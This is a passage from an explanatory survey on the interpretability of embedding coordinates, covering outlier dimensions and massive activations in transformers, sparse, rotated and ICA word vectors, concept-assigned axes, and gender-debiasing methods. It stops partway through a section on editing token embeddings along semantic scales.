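Outliers can make cosine similarity almost useless. Take the vectors (100, 1, 2) and (100, −2, 1). Their cosine is 0.9995, although the last two coordinates alone would give a cosine of 0. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this effect by splitting the cosine into one part per coordinate:

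u_i v_i / (|u| |v|)

In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, a 2019 language model, one coordinate accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity between random tokens. Removing a single coordinate from XLNet's last layer left similarities that explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones. Static vectors and token embeddings were much less affected. Removing one coordinate from the token embeddings of GPT-2, BERT or XLNet left similarities that explained 99.9% of the variance.

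This also weakens Ethayarajh's evidence on how much a word's vector changes with context, because Timkey and van Schijndel found his measures very sensitive to these few coordinates. A simple correction, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, made similarities agree better with human judgements in almost all layers.

The outliers responded strongly to whether a token came first in the text or was a full stop, which may affect Karwa and Singh's results for GPT-2. If a coordinate is 300 on the first token and near zero elsewhere, its average is 60 in a five-token sentence and about 43 in a seven-token one, so the average becomes a measure of sentence length. Passive, hedged, intensified and negated sentences are longer than their partners, and these properties needed only one to six coordinates in GPT-2. Quantity, polarity and tense usually leave the length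 unchanged and needed 8 to 76. Definiteness is an exception because it needed only one coordinate, but changing it often changes the first word. This explanation is speculative, and the counts for BERT and MPNet do not follow the same pattern.

*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) linked BERT's outliers to how common a token is. The size of coordinate 381 correlated most strongly with token frequency in the middle layers, where removing it also did the most damage. For coordinate 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers. Removing both coordinates eliminated a common attention pattern, in which many tokens attend to punctuation or to the special markers at the start and end of the text. The researchers found no such outliers in transformers for proteins or audio, which have vocabularies of only 30 to 40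 tokens.

These studies seem to disagree about how important the outliers are. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed coordinates in one layer at a time. Zeroing the ones that dominated cosine similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly affected predictions. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed outliers in every layer, which can also disrupt attention and normalisation. Zeroing can also exaggerate the importance of outliers, as it may have done for GloVe's coordinates 31 and 26.

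### Outliers in newer models

Newer models also have coordinates that track frequency. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen, OLMo 2 and Gemma. Each model had 4 to 38 coordinates with extreme values on at least half of all inputs.

Zeroing the outlier coordinates made most of the models noticeably worse at predicting the next token. Zeroing the 12 outliers in Llama 3 8B lowered its accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8%, and zeroing the 38 in the Qwen model lowered its accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Zeroing the outliers had very little effect in the Gemma and OPT models.

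In most of the models, these outlier coordinates make the model more likely to predict common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outliers in Pythia 12B and zeroed all other coordinates, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts. When they zeroed the outliers in Llama, the number of different tokens it predicted rose from 8,034 to 12,030. Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite in BERT, which predicted common tokens more often without its outliers. The two studies used different kinds of model and defined outliers differently.

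Suppose an outlier coordinate is close to 10 on every input, and the output table has 0.3 at that position for "the" and 0 for "cardboard". The coordinate then adds about 10 × 0.3 = 3 to the score of "the" on every input, which multiplies its odds against "cardboard" by about 20. Other coordinates can outweigh this when a rarer word fits the context. Some of the damage from zeroing an outlier may come from losing this constant boost to common words.

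A different kind of outlier, the massive activation, occurs in the middle layers and only on certain tokens, usually the first token or punctuation. Macocco and colleagues describe these values as about 1,000 times the average and typically found in four or fewer coordinates per model. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports massive activations in all 12 open models it examines, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Massive activations occur alongside attention sinks, which are tokens with little meaning that attract a large share of attention.

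According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a single feed-forward layer produces these values when one input coordinate, the gating channel, is extreme enough. Later layers mostly carry the values forward in the residual stream. A single coordinate can therefore act as a switch with a large effect, but whether it turns on depends on the kind of token, not on a property such as gender or negation.

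*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested whether the outliers appear because the residual stream is used for too many purposes. The experiment gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the final answer. The outliers reappeared in that channel, at fixed coordinates and on the first token. The paper takes this as evidence that they serve a function, although the Adam optimizer might create outliers in any vector it trains.

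Massive activations are unlikely to encode facts or word meanings. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) followed the affected token's vector in Qwen3-4B and found that its size and direction hardly changed between tasks and inputs, so the vector cannot distinguish a text about Paris from one about Rome.

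## Methods that give coordinates a meaning

Training on text alone rarely produces coordinates that people can name, so researchers have tried methods that favour particular axes. Some penalise vectors with many non-zero numbers. Others rotate finished vectors to more readable axes, or assign a concept to each coordinate before training. These methods usually do better on the word intrusion test and similar measures, but some badly distort the similarities between words.

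### Sparse and non-negative vectors

In 2012, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell introduced non-negative sparse embedding, which describes each word with a few positive numbers and sets the rest to zero. Prouteau and colleagues describe it as close to GloVe, because it also factorises a table of co-occurrence counts. Let x_i be the row of the table for word i, a_i the word's new vector, and D a matrix with one row for each new coordinate. The method minimises the sum, over all words, of

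|x_i − a_i D|² + λ × (|a_i1| + … + |a_id|)

while keeping every number in a_i at zero or above. The first term makes the new vectors reproduce the table, and the second favours zeros. The rows of D also have a maximum length, since the method could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the vectors and enlarging D. Without negative numbers, a word has to be a sum of parts, and one part can't cancel another.

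*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) applies a similar objective to word vectors that have already been trained. Here x_i is a dense vector from a program such as word2vec, and the new vector has more coordinates, between 500 and 3,000. The extra coordinates could help with superposition, because features that had to share 300 axes can have their own. People did better on a word intrusion test with the sparse vectors than with the originals.

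*SPINE* uses a neural network instead. The network computes a longer list of values between 0 and 1 from a dense word vector, then tries to rebuild the original vector from the list. The list becomes the word's new vector. According to *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020), the network minimises

λ₁ × reconstruction loss + λ₂ × average sparsity loss + λ₃ × partial sparsity loss

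The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors. The average sparsity loss penalises a coordinate if its average over all words exceeds a target, which Prouteau and colleagues set at 0.15. The partial sparsity loss adds up z × (1 − z) for every value z, a term that is zero when z is 0 or 1 and highest when z is 0.5. Without this loss, the network could meet the target by giving most words values near 0.15, and the coordinate would not clearly include or exclude any of them.

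Dense vectors score far below SPINE's 75% on the word intrusion test. Musil and Mareček got 31% for word2vec, and Şenel, Utlu and colleagues got 28% for GloVe in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018). The studies used different texts and judges, and Musil and Mareček tested both ends of each coordinate, but these differences can't easily explain such a large gap.

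However, SPINE scored only 36% when Prouteau and colleagues tested it on their much larger French vocabulary. Some coordinates were still clear, such as one with "suffrage", "urne" (ballot box) and "législative" (legislative) at the top and "colmatage" (sealing) as the intruder. But in 19% of the tasks people saw no connection between any of the words, and in 14% they were sure of the wrong answer. Prouteau and colleagues did not test the dense vectors that SPINE started from, so we can't tell how much of SPINE's advantage remained.

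Sparse vectors can also be much worse at representing similarity. Şenel and colleagues compared several methods on the same Wikipedia text, with a vocabulary of 287,847 words. The similarity score in the table is the average correlation with human judgements across 13 datasets.

| Vectors | Coordinates | Word similarity | Analogies solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 0.552 | 71.0% |
| Sparse coding of GloVe | 3,000 | 0.538 | 54.5% |
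| word2vec with non-negative updates | 300 | 0.519 | 21.8% |
| SPINE, applied to GloVe | 1,000 | 0.207 | 12.6% |

SPINE had done much better on word similarity with its original vocabulary of 15,000 words, so a large vocabulary seems to harm both its readability and its accuracy. But none of the three interpretable methods did worse than GloVe at classifying film reviews by sentiment in this comparison. A classifier can learn its own weights for the coordinates, whereas an analogy test requires the correct word to have the highest cosine similarity.

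### Naming the sparse coordinates

Someone usually still has to name sparse coordinates by reading their word lists. *Word Equations* avoids this by using word vectors as the rows of D, so each coordinate is named after a word. The method describes "carbon" as 0.79 × "nitrogen" + 0.3 × "fossil" + 0.13 × "wood" + 0.11 × "global" plus smaller terms. Eleven more coordinates represent grammatical properties, such as being a noun, because grammar would otherwise be spread over many word coordinates.

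With about 20 non-zero numbers per word, accuracy on analogies fell from 88% to 20%, while accuracy on film reviews rose from 85.4% to 86.5%. With 127 non-zero numbers per word, analogy accuracy was 50%. Multiplying those sparse vectors by D to make them dense again raised it to 83%, so the sparse vectors still contained most of the information, but the cosines between them did not reflect it well.

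Even a coordinate that already has a name may need interpretation. In the film review classifier, the "shall" coordinate had a large positive weight, which is hard to explain from the name alone. Its top words were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so it seems to measure a formal, old-fashioned tone, which is probably rare in angry reviews.

Balogh, Berend and colleagues, in *Interpretability of Hungarian embedding spaces using a knowledge base*, took names from ConceptNet, a database of statements such as "an eagle is a bird". They made sparse vectors with 1,000 coordinates for about 17,000 Hungarian words. In their least sparse version, a word had only three or four non-zero numbers on average. They then scored each pair of a concept c and a coordinate b by

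max(0, ln [P(c, b) / (P(c) × P(b))])

P(c) is the share of words that ConceptNet connects to the concept, P(b) is the share with a positive value on the coordinate, and P(c, b) is the share that meets both conditions. Each coordinate gets the concept with the highest score.

Some labels fit well. The coordinate labelled "adult" has the Hungarian words for "mature", "grow up", "adult" and "adult education" near the top. But a coordinate about plant tissue was labelled "hard disk", and one about mortar and plaster was labelled "audacity". Both of these labels scored higher than "adult".

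The formula helps to explain this, because it gives rare concepts higher scores. If ConceptNet connects a concept to only one of the 17,000 words, and that word is one of seven on a coordinate, the score is ln(17,000 / 7), or about 7.8. "Hard disk" scored 7.82, so its label may be based on a single word. The good labels are also weaker evidence than they look, because Balogh and colleagues started from Numberbatch vectors, which are partly based on ConceptNet. Their method may therefore be recovering information that came from ConceptNet.

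### Rotating the axes

Rotations avoid the loss of similarity because they preserve the cosine between every pair of vectors. *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability* (Park, Bak and Oh, 2017) takes its rotations from psychology, where researchers use them to interpret questionnaires. In one example, a question about defining engineering problems had weights of 0.76 and −0.39 on two unnamed factors. After rotation, these became 0.83 and 0.15, so the question belonged mainly to one factor, problem solving.

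For word vectors, let x_ij be the value of word i on coordinate j. The rotation minimises

(1 − κ) × R + κ × C

R multiplies the squares of a word's values on each pair of coordinates, then adds up these products over all pairs and all words. It is small when each word has few large values. C does the same for each pair of words on a single coordinate, summed over all coordinates, and is small when few words have large values on each coordinate. The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of R and C.

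The axes with the smallest total need not be the ones a person would choose. For "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" on the royal and male axes, R is 4. "King" and "queen" contribute 2 each (1² × 1², counted in both orders), and the other two words contribute nothing. After the 45-degree rotation from the earlier example, R is 1. With κ = 0, the rotated axes therefore have the smaller total, as they did under the penalty on absolute values.

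The rotation made many coordinates easier to interpret. Park, Bak and Oh chose five coordinates at random before and after rotating their word2vec vectors. The top words for one of the original coordinates were "householder", "asked", "indicted", "there" and "ethnic". For one of the rotated coordinates, they were "twitter", "facebook", "youtube", "myspace" and "internet".

They used a distance ratio like the one described earlier instead of asking people to find intruders. The ratio is higher when the intruder is farther from the top words. The best rotation raised it from 1.26 to 1.60 for word2vec and from 1.10 to 1.29 for GloVe. Word2vec's similarity and analogy scores did not change, as expected from the algebra, and its accuracy on four classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point.

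By the same measure, the sparse vectors of Faruqui and colleagues did worse than the dense word2vec vectors they came from (1.09 against 1.26), although people had found the sparse ones easier to read. The measure may be unfair to sparse vectors. If two words share no non-zero coordinates, their cosine is 0 however related they are, so most distances may be nearly equal and the ratio close to 1. Comparisons before and after a rotation don't have this problem, because rotation keeps all distances between words the same.

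### A total that rotation cannot change

Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, proved that there is a measure of interpretability whose total no rotation can increase. After scaling every word vector to length 1, he defined the interpretability of coordinate k as the sum, over all pairs of words i and j, of

x_ik × x_jk × (x_i · x_j)

The sum is high when similar words have similar values on the coordinate. If the word vectors are the rows of W, the sum for coordinate k is the k-th diagonal entry of (WᵀW)². A rotation Q changes this matrix to Qᵀ(WᵀW)²Q but does not change the sum of its diagonal, which is the total over all coordinates. A rotation can therefore only make some coordinates more interpretable at the expense of others.

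In the king and queen example, once all four vectors have length 1, the royal axis scores 1 and the male axis scores 9. After a 45-degree rotation, both axes score 5 and the total is still 10.

However, this result limits only one measure and does not rule out a rotation that makes more coordinates readable to people. The principal components are the axes that put as much of the total score as possible into the first few coordinates. On these axes, a coordinate's score is the square of the sum x_1k² + x_2k² + …, and that sum measures how widely the words spread along the coordinate. This spread doesn't determine whether people can name a direction's meaning. Rotation doesn't conserve the distance ratio that Park, Bak and Oh used, since their rotations raised its overall value.

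Zobnin also tested whether retraining produces the same coordinates. He trained fastText vectors with 100 coordinates twice on Russian Wikipedia and collected the 50 highest and 50 lowest words on each coordinate. He then matched the coordinates of the two models by how many of these words they shared. The overlap was much larger for the leading principal components than for the original coordinates, and the leading components kept almost the same order. This is good evidence that, at least in fastText, the original axes are largely an accident of the training run.

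The leading components of several Russian models had recognisable themes, including function words, surnames, fairy-tale characters and words from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The later components were less stable. Many have nearly the same spread, and when two directions have equal spread, any rotation of the pair is an equally good choice.

### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) can distinguish between directions with equal spread. Engineers developed it to separate mixed signals, such as a recording of several people talking at once. As Musil and Mareček explain, ICA first centres the vectors on zero and rescales them to have a variance of 1 along every axis. This step, called whitening, removes the differences that principal component analysis depends on. ICA then looks for the directions along which the values are least like a bell curve. A sum of many independent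 quantities tends towards a bell curve, so a direction far from that shape is less likely to be a mixture.

Suppose 10% of words are about sound and 10% are about animals, and that the two properties are independent. An axis that measures only sound has a kurtosis of 8.1, compared with 3 for a bell curve. An axis that mixes sound and animals equally has a kurtosis of 5.6, and one that mixes hundreds of such properties would have a kurtosis close to 3. All of these axes have a variance of 1, so only the shape of the distribution shows which one is unmixed.

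This may also explain why 255 of the 300 GloVe coordinates in the earlier study by Şenel and colleagues passed a test for a bell curve, as mixtures of many properties would. But ICA can't separate two properties that both follow bell curves, because every rotation of the pair looks the same. It also assumes that the properties are independent, which real properties seldom are.

Musil and Mareček found components for specific ideas. In vectors trained on fiction, the top words on component 398 included "rumble", "booming", "roar" and "wail", and those on component 110 included "cats", "predators", "rats" and "lions". When they multiplied each word's values on the two components, "growl", "barking", "purr" and "growls" had the highest products. In vectors trained on news, the top words on one component were surnames of famous people named David.

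ICA raised Musil and Mareček's intrusion score from 31% to 42%. That score is better than it sounds because the test covered both ends of every component, and about 70% of the components had most of their strongly associated words at one end. If only one end of each component can be readable and people guess on the other, the highest possible score is about 60%. On that assumption, a little over half of the components were readable.

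Rotating to principal components did not help. GPT-3.5 found 27% of the intruders for principal components, 28% for the original word2vec dimensions and 46% for ICA. GPT-4 found 51% for ICA and 27% for the original dimensions. ICA starts from random values, but when Musil and Mareček ran it twice on the same vectors, a large share of the components from one run each closely matched exactly one component from the other.

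In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023), Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how much of a word's meaning lies in its largest coordinates. They kept the k largest values of each vector, ignoring signs, and removed the rest. The table gives the average correlation with human similarity judgements over six datasets.

| Values kept per word | Original axes | Principal components | Factor rotation | ICA |
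|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 300 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

When each word keeps only its largest value, two words have a cosine of 0 unless that value is on the same coordinate, so the first row measures how often similar words have the same main coordinate. With ten values, ICA keeps about 80% of the full score and the original axes about 40%. All four columns end at 0.48, as we would expect if the vectors differ only by a rotation. ICA and factor rotation therefore make the vectors easier to summarise without adding information. The test doesn't involve reading the coordinates, but ICA does better than the original axes here, as it does in the intruder results.

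### Assigning a concept to each coordinate

None of the rotations above lets a researcher decide in advance what coordinate 31 will mean. Şenel and colleagues did so by changing GloVe's training objective. They divided the vocabulary of *Roget's Thesaurus* into 300 groups of related words, such as food, warfare and government, and gave each group one of 300 coordinates. For each pair of words i and j that occur together, they added to GloVe's squared error the term

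k × [sum of g(w_il) + sum of g(c_jl)]

The first sum covers only the coordinates l whose groups contain word i, and the second only those whose groups contain word j. As before, w and c are the word and context vectors. The function g is a cost that falls as the value rises:

- g(x) = ½ × exp(−2x) if x is below 0.5
- g(x) = 1 / (4e × x) otherwise

The penalty for a food word is 3.7 when its value on the food coordinate is −1, 0.5 when the value is 0, and about 0.05 when it is 2, so training raises low values strongly and high values only weakly. Unlike GloVe's own objective, this penalty changes when the axes rotate.

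The added term acts directly on less than 0.05% of the numbers in the word vectors, because only 16,242 of the 287,847 words belong to a group. It affects other words indirectly, because GloVe gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. For example, "guerrilla" and "insurgency" have high values on the warfare coordinate, although neither word is in the thesaurus group.

The same process can spread a mistake. The words near the top of the taste coordinate include "polish", "classical" and "artistic", but also "kraków", "warsaw" and "katarzyna". The thesaurus lists "polish" as a word for refinement, but in lowercased Wikipedia text it often means "from Poland", which seems to be why the Polish names are there.

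Five people took an intrusion test with one list for each coordinate. On average they found 85 of 300 intruders (28%) for ordinary GloVe and 212 (71%) for the new vectors. The lowest score for the new vectors, 170, was above the highest for GloVe, 97. The 71% average is close to SPINE's 75%, and the lists came from a larger vocabulary, the 50,000 most frequent words.

The method did little or no harm to performance. The word similarity score rose from 0.552 to 0.579, and accuracy on analogies rose from 71.0% to 71.2%. The thesaurus may explain the higher similarity score, since it gives the program information about which words people consider related. Accuracy on film reviews rose to 78.3%, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper gives GloVe's accuracy as 72.6% in one table and 77.3% in another.

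Editing a readable coordinate may still work poorly. The added term rewards high values for food words on the food coordinate, but it does not prevent training from also storing information about food in other coordinates, or other information in the food coordinate. Other researchers have reserved a coordinate for gender and added terms meant to keep gender out of the other coordinates.

### Concepts as directions in ordinary vectors

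Şenel and colleagues also include a simple baseline that shows how much of this meaning GloVe had already learned. They averaged the ordinary GloVe vectors of the words in each thesaurus group, which gave 300 directions. They took the dot product of each word's vector with every direction and used the 300 results as that word's new coordinates. As a second baseline, they used the vectors of 300 randomly chosen words as the directions.

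They scored all of these with a looser version of their earlier category measure, which compares the words with the most extreme values on each coordinate with the SEMCAT word lists. The two versions of the score differ in the minimum number of words that can count as a category.

| Coordinates | Score, at least 5 words | Score, at least 10 words | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 29.2 | 19.2 | 0.552 |
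| Directions of random words | 47.6 | 33.8 | 0.115 |
| Directions of thesaurus groups | 65.0 | 54.0 | 0.252 |
| Concepts assigned during training | 65.2 | 45.9 | 0.579 |

Ordinary GloVe vectors read along the thesaurus directions were about as interpretable as vectors trained with assigned concepts, and more interpretable on the stricter score. Even the directions of random words were much more interpretable than GloVe's own axes. The concepts were therefore already in the ordinary vectors as directions, and the extra training mainly aligned them with the axes.

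The thesaurus directions aren't at right angles to each other, so using them as axes changes the similarities between words. If U is the matrix with these directions as its columns, the new vectors are WU and their dot products are WUUᵀWᵀ. These equal the original dot products, WWᵀ, if U is a rotation, but generally don't otherwise. Concepts that overlap, such as government and warfare, count more than once. Someone who only wants to read the vectors can read along the new directions and keep the original vectors for comparisons. Separate, readable axes that also preserve similarity need a further constraint, such as the term that Şenel and colleagues added during training.

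### Readable axes in a language model's token embeddings

These methods mostly apply to static word vectors, but Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, tried to give meaning to the coordinates of token embeddings while training a language model. Their objective, which they call coherence, comes from topology. Unlike sparsity, it restricts which tokens can score high on a coordinate, not just how many.

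The method first makes all the numbers in the embedding table positive. Let m_ij be the value of token i on coordinate j, and r_i the whole vector of token i. Each token gets a weight on the coordinate:

v_i = m_ij² / (m_1j² + m_2j² + …)

If only two tokens have values well above zero, 3 and 1, their weights are about 0.9 and 0.1. The weighted average of the token vectors gives a centre, p_j, and the variance of the coordinate is

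v_1 × |r_1 − p_j|² + v_2 × |r_2 − p_j|² + …

The variance is low if the tokens with high values on the coordinate are close together in the embedding space, as the names of months might be. The training objective penalises high variance, both among these tokens and among the coordinates on which each token scores high. Another penalty makes sure that each token has at least one coordinate that describes it well and that every coordinate is useful for at least one token.

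Gaukstad and colleagues tested a tiny version of BERT with two transformer blocks, 256 coordinates and a vocabulary of 2,000 whole words. They gave the top ten words on each coordinate to Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, and asked it whether all ten belonged to one category. Over five training runs, an average of 88 of the 256 coordinates passed. When they only made the numbers positive, no coordinates passed. The model predicted hidden words with 52.4% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for an ordinary embedding table, and each round of training took about twice as long.

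The zero partly reflects a strict test. One list that failed contained "scotland", "australia", "wales", "cardiff", "ireland", "virginia", "india" and "pennsylvania", along with "moving" and "located". But a second measure, which didn't use Claude, gave a similar result. It compared each coordinate's top 20 words with groups of neighbouring words in the ordinary embedding table. On average, 77 coordinates shared more than half of their words with such a group, compared with one coordinate when the numbers were only positive. The researchers did not test a sparsity penalty or ICA on the same token embeddings, so it is unclear whether coherence does better than the older methods. It is also unclear whether the method works with the much larger vocabularies of current language models, where many tokens are only pieces of words.

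Many of the readable coordinates repeat one another. Of the 81 coordinates that passed Claude's test in the first training run, eleven were for numbers and eight were for years. "1999" was among the top ten words on five of the year coordinates, so removing the property of being a year from "1999" would probably require changing several coordinates, even though each is easy to name.

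## Changing a word vector by hand along one coordinate or direction

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) probably made the clearest attempt at a one-coordinate edit in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*. They trained GloVe vectors, called GN-GloVe (gender-neutral GloVe), that were designed to hold gender information only in the last coordinate. Anyone who wanted vectors without gender could then delete that coordinate.

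### A coordinate reserved for gender

The method uses dictionary definitions to divide the vocabulary into male words such as "waiter", female words such as "waitress" and neutral words such as "doctor". Let g_w be the last coordinate of word w and a_w the list of its other coordinates. Training minimises

J_G + 0.8 × J_D + 0.8 × J_E

J_G is GloVe's usual squared error. J_D pushes the male and female words apart on the last coordinate:

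J_D = −|sum of g_w over male words − sum of g_w over female words|

All values have to stay between −1 and 1, so this term can't push them apart without limit. J_E is meant to keep gender out of the other coordinates of neutral words. It is the sum, over all neutral words, of

(v · a_w)²

Here v is the average difference between male words and their female counterparts on the other coordinates. The program recalculates v at the start of each pass through the data.

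In one test, GN-GloVe and ordinary GloVe each had to pick which of four word pairs was most like "he" and "she". The correct answer was the pair that differs in gender by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress". GN-GloVe was right 97.7% of the time and GloVe 80.2%. On 40 questions built from two pairs not used to train GN-GloVe, accuracy fell to 75% for GN-GloVe and 57.5% for GloVe. GN-GloVe was slightly less accurate than GloVe on general analogies (68.9% against 70.8%), but scored higher on most word similarity tests.

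Zhao and colleagues also tested how removing the coordinate affects a program. They used different sets of vectors to train a system that works out which noun a pronoun refers to. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", "he" refers to the CEO, which fits a stereotype. Replacing "he" with "she" makes the sentence go against the stereotype. The table shows F1 scores, which account for both missed links and wrong ones.

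| Vectors | Standard test | Fits the stereotype | Goes against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 66.5 | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| GN-GloVe | 66.2 | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| GN-GloVe without the last coordinate | 65.9 | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 |
| GloVe without a gender direction | 66.2 | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 |

Deleting the coordinate narrowed the gap by 4.4 points and lowered the score on the standard test by only 0.3 points. This is good evidence that the coordinate held gender information that the system used, and little else that it needed. But more than half of the original gap remained. Some of what remained may come from the text used to train the pronoun system, so it doesn't show exactly how much gender information was left in the vectors.

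The coordinate also mixes the gender in a word's definition with the gender people associate with the word. "Waiter" and "waitress" are far apart on it, as intended, but "doctor" and "housekeeper" also lean in opposite directions, although both are gender-neutral by definition.

Deleting the last coordinate is easier than using it to turn "waiter" into "waitress", which would probably take more than reversing its sign. If the other coordinates held no gender information, v would be zero and J_E would have no effect. J_E also applies only to neutral words, so "waiter" and "waitress" can still differ on every coordinate. Changing the last coordinate from −1 to 1 shifts GloVe's predicted log count by at most 2, which is a factor of about 7.4 in the count.

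### Removing a gender direction

GN-GloVe can't debias existing vectors because it has to learn its own from scratch, as *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) points out. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) had already presented a way to edit trained vectors. It used word2vec vectors with 300 coordinates, trained on Google News and scaled to length 1.

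They took ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector from the other in each. The first principal component of these differences explained most of their variation, so they used it as the gender direction, g. They then changed the vector w of every word that isn't gendered by definition to

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

The subtraction leaves a vector with no component along g, and the division restores its length to 1. If w · g is 0.3 and g is spread evenly over the 300 coordinates, the subtraction changes every coordinate, each by only about 0.017.

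A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both words have the same values outside the gender direction and equal but opposite values along it. A neutral word such as "babysit" is then equally close to both. This also removes real differences in meaning, since people can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it.

Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies generated from "she" and "he" to be stereotyped before the edit, and 6% afterwards. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the edited ones with "physician". Scores on two similarity tests and one analogy test changed by no more than 0.4 points, so by these measures the edit made the intended change and affected little else.

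### Gender in what remains

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information survived both methods. They left out words that are gendered by definition and labelled each remaining word male or female by which side of the "he" minus "she" direction it was on in the original vectors. They then tried to recover these labels from the edited vectors.

In one test, a program divided the 1,000 most strongly gendered words into two clusters without seeing the labels. In another, a classifier learned from 1,000 labelled words and predicted the labels of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate in both tests.

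| Test | Vectors | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Gender direction removed | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Clustering | GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classification | Gender direction removed | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Classification | GN-GloVe | 98.65% | 96.53% |

For GN-GloVe, "before" means ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. Gonen and Goldberg don't state whether they deleted GN-GloVe's reserved gender coordinate before the tests. If they kept it, the GN-GloVe results overstate how much gender information the other coordinates hold. The word2vec results don't have this problem, because the edited vectors have no component along g. The words in both tests were the most strongly gendered in the vocabulary, so accuracy would probably be lower for typical words.

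The gender information survives because the edit barely changes the similarities between neutral words. Before the vectors are scaled back to length 1, the dot product of two edited words is

w · v − (w · g)(v · g)

Across 327 occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with g. If two words both have a cosine of this size, the edit changes their dot product by only 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064. Even if both cosines were 0.3, it would change by only 0.09. After the edit, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so a classifier that has learned to label those words female will label "nurse" female too.

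To confirm this, Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. In the word2vec vectors, debiasing lowered the correlation between this count and the word's original gender score only from 0.741 to 0.686.

GN-GloVe has the same weakness. J_E penalises neutral words for lying along v, one direction among hundreds, while J_G still rewards vectors that reproduce the original word counts. If "nurse" and "receptionist" appear near many of the same words in the text, training will keep them close together.

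Gender can matter more for particular pairs of words. Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated that the gender direction accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After their edit, "receptionist" was no longer among the occupations closest to "softball". They called such links indirect bias but warned that two words that lean toward the same gender can be similar for good reasons, as "mathematician" and "geometry" are.

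It is therefore unclear how much more an editor should remove. Care work is statistically associated with women, so anything in the vector of "nurse" that marks it as care work also helps to predict its gender label. Removing every such clue would damage the meaning of the word. If the clues remain, a program that sorts job applications can favour one gender without using g, which was Gonen and Goldberg's main concern. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) takes a middle course by removing another dominant direction before the gender direction. This lowered clustering accuracy further and kept most of the other information in the vectors.

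### Moving words along 28 scales in a language model

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) ran the most direct test of hand edits to token embeddings. They used Gemma 3, an open model from Google, in sizes of 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They repeated the analysis on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters and found similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

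They built a direction for each of 28 scales, such as kind–cruel, foolish–wise and beautiful–ugly. Each scale had ten pairs of antonyms, all of them single tokens. If p_j and n_j are the token embeddings of the two words in pair j, the direction is

d = (1/10) × sum over j of (p_j − n_j) / |p_j − n_j|

Dividing by the length gives every pair equal weight. Averaging reduces the influence of anything specific to one pair, such as a second meaning of one of the words.

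To check the directions, they used a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. An average of 24 people had rated each word on each scale. For each of 301 words, they compared the average rating with the cosine between the word's token embedding and the scale's direction. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. These are strong results for vectors that no layer has processed, although a correlation of 0.7 still leaves about half of the variance in the ratings unexplained.

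The 28 directions are not independent, since many pairs have a cosine between 0.1 and 0.3, though many others are below 0.05. The cosines between directions had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlations between the same scales in the survey of human judgements. Three principal components explained 40% to 55% of the variation in the words' positions on all 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales were unrelated. The first component ran from bad to good and the third roughly from calm to active, much like two of the three ratings that Osgood's group used in the 1950s. The second ran from words such as "plain" to words such as "spicy", which is closer to vividness than to strength, the group's other rating.

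### How the side effects grow

Kozlowski and colleagues then edited the words. They added a multiple of a scale's direction to a word's token embedding, with a length equal to 0.35 times that of the embedding, and rescaled the result to the original length:

w′ = |w| × (w + 0.35 |w| u) / |w + 0.35 |w| u|

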